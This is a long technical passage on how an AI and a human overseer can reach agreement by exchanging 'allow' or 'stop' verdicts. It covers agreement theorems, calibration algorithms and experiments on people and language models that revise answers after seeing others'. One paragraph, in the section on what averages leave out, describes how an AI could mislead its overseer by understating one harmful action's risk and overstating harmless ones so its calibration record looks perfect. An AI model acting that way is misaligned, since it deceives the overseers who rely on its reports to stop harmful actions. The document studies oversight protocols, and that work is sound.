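*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies parties who reason perfectly but start with different priors. They exchange messages about one or more quantities, and as long as they disagree, some message must eventually split one of their cells. After enough splits, the cells are so fine that a single prior could account for everyone's posteriors. The parties adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's analysis. For two parties and one quantity, the number of messages is at most proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of states, which is about a billion for thirty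 yes-or-no sensors.

Nayebi's lower bound is much smaller. For M tasks and N parties, some problems require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. With two parties, one task and ε at 0.1, this is only a few bits. Nayebi proved the bound for parties who share a prior, so it doesn't show that different priors must make agreement slow. The dependence on D appears only in the upper bound. The factor N² is also questionable when messages are public, because it counts every pair of parties separately, while one announcement can inform many of them. When Nayebi adds noisy messages and limits on computing power, the upper bounds become exponential in the number of states.

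In the same paper, messages limited to one of three words do as well as exact numbers, up to a constant factor. An imaginary observer hears every message but has no evidence of its own, so both parties can work out its current estimate. Each party says "high" if its own estimate is more than ε/4 above the observer's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. In the case of the two red tests, the observer starts at 0.10. With ε at 0.1, an AI that has seen red is at 0.31 and says "high", and one that has seen green is at 0.03 and says "low". The overseer learns the color from this message. She could not learn it from "allow", because that verdict depends on a fixed threshold, while "high" and "low" depend on the observer's estimate, which changes during the conversation.

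### Turning a model into a calibrated participant

Collina and colleagues also give an algorithm that lets any predictive model take part. The model's own prediction determines the first verdict, and a separate forecaster handles each later round using a method that Georgy Noarov and colleagues published in 2023. For each group of cases, the method limits how far the forecasts can drift from the actual outcomes, even if future cases don't resemble past ones. The total error in a group grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. Ignoring constants, 10,000 cases give a total error of about 100, or 0.01 per case.

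The forecasters for later rounds take as input the exchange so far, not the model's evidence about the current case. Suppose the robot says "stop", the operator says "allow", and 30% of past exchanges like this were about harmful pulls. The robot can then be calibrated by answering "allow" every time, whether the bracket is slightly bent or has collapsed.

The guarantee also requires many cases, a number that grows with the fifth power of the number of verdicts and in proportion to 1/(ε²δ²). With two verdicts, one probability of harm, and ε and δ at 0.1, it requires 2⁵/(0.1² × 0.1²) = 320,000 cases, not counting an unspecified constant and a factor for the chance that the method fails. A robot that proposes 500 pulls a day would need 640 days to produce that many. With ε and δ at 0.2, it would need 20,000 cases, or 40 days. These are worst-case figures, and the record may match the predictions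 much sooner.

The algorithm takes care of the AI's side only. That the overseer is calibrated remains an assumption, which only experiments with people can test.

For more than two parties, Collina and colleagues let one party act as a hub. The hub must be calibrated with respect to every other party's latest message, and the others only with respect to the hub's. They prove that this produces agreement among parties who exchange numbers. If everyone is within ε/2 of the hub, then everyone is within ε of everyone else. That last step fails for verdicts, although they say the same approach extends to them. Suppose a monitor is the hub and says "stop" at 0.42, the operator says "allow" at 0.38, and the supervisor says "stop" at 0.99. The operator and the monitor are nearly indifferent, and the supervisor's verdict matches the monitor's, so both the operator and the supervisor approximately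 agree with the hub. But the supervisor thinks the operator's "allow" is 0.59 worse than stopping. A designer can avoid this problem by acting on the hub's verdict, which nobody in the group thinks is much worse than their own.

### What the averages leave out

Calibration gives little assurance about a rare case that is unlike the others. Suppose the AI gave a 0.05 probability of harm to each of the 1,000 cases in a group. Of these, 990 involved familiar shelving, and 40 of those pulls were harmful. The other ten involved a new type of shelving, and all were harmful. That makes 50 harmful cases in 1,000, as predicted, although the AI's probability was 20 times too low for the new shelving. The forecasting method can handle extra groups, so a designer who knows about the new shelving can give it its own group, but ten cases are too few to calibrate on. Designers also can't set up groups for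 dangers they haven't thought of.

The parties may also fail to agree in a fraction δ of cases. If δ is a tenth and one action in a hundred is catastrophic, every catastrophic action could be among the unresolved cases. Defaulting to "stop" in those cases would block the catastrophic actions, but also the harmless ones.

An AI could also exploit the averaging on purpose. If it wanted a particular harmful pull to go ahead, it could understate that pull's risk and overstate the risk of harmless ones in the same group, and its record would look perfect. Collina and colleagues assume the parties act in good faith.

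The theorem guarantees only that the exchange improves on the parties' first verdicts, and by more if many exchanges run long. It does not guarantee the decision they would reach by pooling their evidence. With the red and green tests and a threshold of 0.4, both parties can be perfectly calibrated and still answer "allow" every time both tests are red.

### Competing with the best joint rule

Collina and colleagues address this last gap in *Collaborative Prediction*, including for parties who exchange only the action each thinks best. They compare the exchange with a set of joint rules, each of which chooses a verdict using both parties' evidence. The aim is for the exchange to do about as well as the best rule in the set, though neither party sees the other's evidence.

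This version differs from the earlier method in two ways. First, each party's predictions must also be right on average when the cases are grouped by what various simple rules, based on that party's own evidence, would have recommended. This prevents a party from ignoring its sensors after the first round. Second, the parties keep talking for a fixed number of rounds, even after their verdicts match, and act on the last verdict. An earlier round may have been the best, and the parties can't know which one was, but in a calibrated exchange the last verdict is almost as good.

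The result depends on a weak learning condition. Whenever some joint rule, which uses both parties' evidence, does better than always giving the same verdict, some rule that uses only one party's evidence must also do at least slightly better. This must hold for every possible series of cases and every subset of it. If it does, the average payoff of the last verdict approaches that of the best joint rule as the number of cases grows, provided the number of rounds also grows, but more slowly.

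For parties who exchange numbers, Collina and colleagues proved that the condition holds when all the rules are linear, meaning that each adds up the evidence with fixed weights. Two perfect reasoners with a common prior therefore end up at least as accurate as the best linear rule on their combined evidence, whatever the prior. They also proved that the parties sometimes have to converse, because no formula that combines only their two opening predictions can match the best linear rule.

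For verdicts, the condition has to be assumed, and the familiar examples violate it. In the symmetric version of the file-deletion story, a joint rule does better than always stopping, but no rule based on the version alone or the code alone does. With the two tests and a threshold of 0.4, stopping only after two reds is better than always allowing. But a party that stops whenever its own test is red earns 0.74 × 2 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.38, less than the 1.50 from always allowing. So any set of joint rules that includes "stop only after two reds" fails the condition, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

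## What people and language models do when they exchange only answers

The theorems assume that both parties give sincere verdicts, infer correctly from each other's verdicts, and share a threshold. Calibration can replace exact inference, but only experiments can show how close people and AI systems come to either. No published experiment appears to have tested repeated "allow" and "stop" verdicts on a shutdown. The nearest evidence comes from games in which people guess repeatedly while watching one another's guesses, studies in which people revise a judgment after an AI's recommendation, and experiments in which language models exchange answers over several rounds.

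### People who watch one another's guesses

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2022), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran a guessing game with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 university students in Mexico City. In each game, an experimenter picked one of two bags at random, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with five blue and two yellow. Seven participants each got a signal that pointed to the right bag with probability 5/7. They all guessed at the same time, saw the guesses of the participants they were linked to, and guessed again, for six rounds on average. Participants earned money if their guess in a randomly chosen round was correct.

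A correct guess pays the same for either bag, so everyone should name the bag they think is more likely. The rules therefore give everyone a threshold of 1/2, and the game cannot show whether people would share a threshold if they chose their own. The first guess also reveals the guesser's signal, because one signal is enough to decide which bag a participant thinks is more likely. Cases like the two red tests, in which a verdict reveals nothing, do not arise.

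People's first guesses are mostly sincere. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, had 833 people play a similar game in groups of 18, with signals that were right 70% of the time. More than 92% of first guesses matched the player's own signal. But these players earned money only for guessing correctly, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. The result is weak evidence of how a party that wants a particular action to go ahead would behave.

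People do much worse at drawing inferences. Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared perfect reasoners with people who adopt the most common guess among themselves and their neighbors in the previous round. They counted how often behavior that perfect reasoning rules out occurred, out of the times it could have.

| Behavior | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A close-knit group sticks to a wrong guess when perfect reasoners would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
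| A player does not copy a neighbor who sees everything the player sees and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A player changes a guess despite having had enough information to work out the majority signal | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| A player reacts to later guesses of a neighbor who sees nothing the player doesn't | 93.1% | 61.4% |

In the close-knit groups in the first row, each person has more links inside the group than outside it. If all members follow the majority and they agree at some point, outsiders can never outvote them. The last row is the clearest case of reacting to a verdict without inferring anything from it. The neighbor's first guess reveals a signal, but later guesses depend only on what the player has already seen.

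Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned as Bayesians. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers' share could be zero and the students' could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. Mistakes also accumulated, and by the fourth round at least one player in 58% of sessions had seen guesses that the model of error-free players could not explain. A party that crosses possible states off a list would have none left at that point, so an AI that runs the procedure with a human needs a rule for verdicts that should have been impossible.

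Perfect reasoning describes very small groups better. Choi, Gale and Kariv studied groups of three in *Behavioral Aspects of Learning in Social Networks* (2005) and found that the theory explained their behavior surprisingly well, with some exceptions. According to Agranov and colleagues, the fit is good once the model lets players make mistakes and allow for the mistakes of others. In *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks* (2018), Grimm and Mengel found that following the majority explained more individual decisions in groups of seven than perfect reasoning did, but each model correctly predicted only 25% to 30% of the beliefs on which groups settled. Their participants gave less weight to neighbors whose information overlapped, as a perfect reasoner would, but only crudely. Agranov and colleagues report that the majority rule again fits much better for the groups of 40 that Choi,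 Goyal and colleagues studied in *Learning in Networks* (2023).

The majority rule can't settle a disagreement between an AI and a single overseer, because each has one vote. If each keeps its own verdict at a tie, the disagreement lasts forever. If the listener always gives way, they agree after one turn on whatever the first speaker said. In the first nine-state example, an overseer who gave way to the AI would do no better than letting the AI decide alone.

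People who infer something from another person's verdict should change their own more readily when that verdict is better evidence. Agranov and colleagues found some evidence of this. Players whose signal put them in the minority among their neighbors tended to stick with their first guess too often, but less so when the majority was larger. Players also copied a better-informed neighbor too rarely, but copied more often if that neighbor had just changed a guess, which showed that the neighbor was taking others' guesses into account.

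Agranov and colleagues then tested whether distrust explained the lack of copying. In one of their networks, nine players are all linked to each other, and one of them, the gatekeeper, is also linked to nine outsiders who see nobody else. In a new version, the gatekeeper received no signal, and everyone knew this. The group did better even though it had one signal fewer. The change removed more than 70% of the errors that gatekeepers had made when their own signal put them in the minority, and players who disagreed with the gatekeeper copied the gatekeeper's guess more often. This is a reason for caution about having an overseer write down a verdict before she hears the AI's. Writing it down first protects the information in her verdict, but she may then be slower to abandon it.

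People can respond differently to two messages that carry the same information. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, let subjects see either the previous person's choice between two options or that person's advice about which to choose. In theory, the choice and the advice are equally informative. Subjects followed the advice more readily than they copied the choice, and they did better as a result. An overseer might likewise respond differently to an AI that recommends "allow" than to one she merely sees going ahead.

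People can still make faulty inferences when they exchange exact numbers. In a 2012 experiment by Corazzini and colleagues, cited by Chandrasekhar and colleagues, groups of four tried to estimate the average of their signals and could pass on any number they liked. Their final estimates counted some signals more than once.

### People who hear an AI's recommendation

Studies of how people respond to AI advice usually allow only one revision, so they don't cover anything after the second turn of an exchange. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. When the suggestion contradicted their first choice, they switched 42.9% of the time. Compared with a bare recommendation, a bar chart of the AI's reasons multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9, and a text version multiplied them by 6.5. Other formats had no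 significant effect, although all the formats contained the same information. Correct inference would depend only on the information, so these differences suggest that participants were persuaded partly by its presentation.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 judgments by clinicians who first diagnosed an image on their own and then saw an AI's diagnosis. The clinician and the AI disagreed in 499 cases, and the clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 (79%) of them. Of the diagnoses they accepted, 96% were correct. When they rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was correct in 32% of cases. Professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, less often than residents did.

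Overall, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. The clinician's first diagnosis had differed from the AI's in only 13 of those 46 cases.

These figures can't show whether the clinicians inferred anything, because with an AI this accurate, a clinician who always gave way would also have a good record. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a better measure, which counts how often people accept the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. The two rates are the same for someone who always gives way, but someone who weighs the AI's answer against useful evidence of her own accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

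To weigh an AI's answer properly, a person also has to know how reliable the AI is. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the researchers told participants that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that it might do well on images people find hard and miss some that look easy. On a yes-or-no question, a person should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own, if the AI's errors are independent of hers. The warning complicates this, because the AI's reliability then depends on the image.

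In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) let a person and an AI exchange sets of candidate answers and written messages, rather than single verdicts, over many rounds. In each round, the person proposes a set and the AI replies with its own. The person decides when to end the exchange. An algorithm adjusts the AI's sets from one problem to the next to limit two kinds of failure: omitting a correct answer that the person already had, and failing to add one that the person had missed.

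The algorithm kept both failures at their target rates in a simulated medical task and in a study with people solving picture puzzles. Adjusting the targets changed people's accuracy predictably. Noorani and colleagues also object to agreement as a goal, because it treats the person and the AI as equals when only the person is accountable for the decision. Their method works whether or not the two agree, and it requires no assumptions about how the person reasons.

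### Language models with different evidence

The experiment closest to an exchange of verdicts is by Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. They first worked out a case in which exchanging answers fails even for perfect reasoners. Three fair coins, a, b and c, each show +1 or −1. Alice sees a and c, and Bob sees b. The probability that "yes" is the right answer is

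1/2 + 0.20a + 0.15ab + 0.10abc.

If a is +1, Alice starts at 0.70 and says "yes". Bob can infer a from her answer, so his probability becomes 0.85 or 0.55, depending on b. He says "yes" in both cases, so Alice never learns b, and they repeat "yes" forever. But if b is −1 and c is +1, the probability is 0.45 and they should say "no". By symmetry, the same failure occurs when a is −1, so their consensus differs from the pooled decision a quarter of the time. If they exchanged probabilities, Alice could infer b from Bob's 0.85 or 0.55 and give the right answer.

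Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks on tasks of this kind. The networks' error fell with each round when they sent probabilities, as the theory predicts, but stopped falling when they sent only answers.

Shi and colleagues then gave two agents maps of the same six-by-six maze, each with half the cells hidden, that together showed the whole maze. The agents took turns for four rounds, sending either the next move they thought best or a probability for each move. Networks trained on mazes improved from round to round when they sent probabilities but not when they sent moves. When the researchers distorted the probabilities, making them too confident and pulling them toward the previous speaker's, performance got worse with each round. A correction that used both the current and the previous probabilities recovered nearly all of the loss.

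General-purpose language models gained less from sending probabilities. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5 and three smaller OpenAI models on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. When the models wrote down their own probabilities, three of the four did no better than when they sent only moves, and the fourth did slightly better. They then trained a small correction on 100 other mazes to calibrate the stated probabilities. This at least doubled the success rate after four rounds, compared with the uncorrected probabilities.

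Part of that gain had little to do with communication. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and a simple rule that replaced forecasts of "up" or "left" worked about as well as the trained correction for one model and slightly worse for GPT-5. When two of the models sent each other their full responses, their success rate was close to zero, although one of them could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. The models had enough information between them, and they failed more because they drew poor inferences from each other's messages than because the messages were insincere.

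In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six copies of a model one passage each. Two of the passages held evidence for answering a question, and the other four were irrelevant. No copy was told which passages the others had. Over three rounds, each copy read one other copy's latest answer and revised its own. A separate program chose whose answer each copy read, and it learned from the scores of past revisions.

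The score measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, from 0 to 1. With the model Qwen3-32B, the copies that held evidence scored about 0.53 on their first answers and the others about 0.15. When the program started with no memory of earlier questions, the average over all six copies rose from 0.28 to 0.35 after three rounds. With Gemma-4-31B, the average fell from about 0.16 to 0.15. After the exchange, neither group's average was close to the first scores of its best-informed members.

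When the two answers differed, a Qwen copy adopted the other's answer 27% of the time and a Gemma copy 16% of the time. Switching this rarely was partly reasonable, since only 19% of the answers Qwen copies read, and 15% of those Gemma copies read, scored higher than the reader's own. But a perfect reasoner with an irrelevant passage would switch much more readily than one with evidence, because it has almost nothing to lose by considering the other's answer.

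Models may also fail to pass on what they know. *PACE* (2026) reports a task in which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was always right when it had all the evidence, but never right when the evidence was split among several copies, whether they voted or debated. About 94% of the text the copies generated was private reasoning that the others could not see, and the messages they sent contained too few details to combine.

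Agents also need a record of the exchange. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had ten copies of a model meet in random pairs for 200 rounds, trying to all agree on one made-up label. No label was correct, so this tests only coordination. Without a record of their partners' past labels, none of the 45 groups ended in agreement. With a record of three or ten past meetings, every group reached full agreement at some point, but some then lost it. Groups of one 14-billion-parameter model ended in agreement in only 6 of 18 runs, and the longer record made them less stable. The theorems' guarantee that a true consensus is permanent did not apply to these agents.

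### Language models that give way

When copies of a model answer the same question with the same evidence, they have no private information to pool, so any change of answer must come from the exchange or from another attempt at the problem. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used this in *Who Convinced Whom?* to measure how copies influence one another. Three copies of a model answered a question, then read one another's responses for three rounds. In a control condition, each copy reconsidered its answer for three rounds without seeing the others. They tested three models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models, on 2,400 questions.

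In many cases, the models changed their answers before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues forced each model to answer as soon as it had read the others' responses. Among the cases where the Qwen model went on to change its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% in the control condition. The figures were 52% and 35% for the Llama model, and 49% and 13% for the Gemma model. When a model changes its answer this early, the reasons it writes afterwards are poor evidence of why it changed. The models did not necessarily just defer to the others, since a model could infer something without writing it down.

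Another copy's answer alone influenced the Qwen model less than that copy's reasoning alone. Seeing only the answer multiplied the odds that the model would choose that answer over its own previous one by about 1.8. Seeing only the reasoning multiplied those odds by about 3.7.

Labels also had a large effect. Presenting the same text as the model's own earlier response, instead of another copy's, raised the odds of the model giving that text's answer by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. A perfect reasoner would treat the two the same when both come from identical copies with identical evidence. All three models responded more sensibly to track records, giving more weight to a speaker with a good record than to one with a poor record. This mattered more than whether the speaker was a professor.

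Debate raised accuracy over a simple vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 for the third. It also raised the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with the control condition. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

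Batra and colleagues also ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. By the end, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control condition. They calculated how many independent voters the three copies were equivalent to, using the formula 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the copies' successes and failures. On the questions that had first divided them, the copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without contact.

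Agents can also abandon correct answers when they switch to one another's answers at the same time. In an example from *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), two of four models first gave the correct answer, D, and two gave C. After they all read one another's responses, both models that had been right switched to C, and one of the others switched to D. The final vote was three to one for the wrong answer. The three models that switched had adopted answers that other models were about to abandon or had no good reason to hold. In a *PACE* trial with 25 hard mathematics problems, debate turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, though the trial is too small to settle how often this happens.

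A question's wording can also sway a group. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) studied groups of language models that repeatedly updated a yes-or-no opinion about a claim. With one of the three models tested, the group followed what the claim asserted, whether or not it was true. An overseer can check for this by asking the AI in one session whether the action is safe and in another whether it is harmful. If both answers are "yes", the AI's verdict depends on the wording, and she can't use it to rule out any states.
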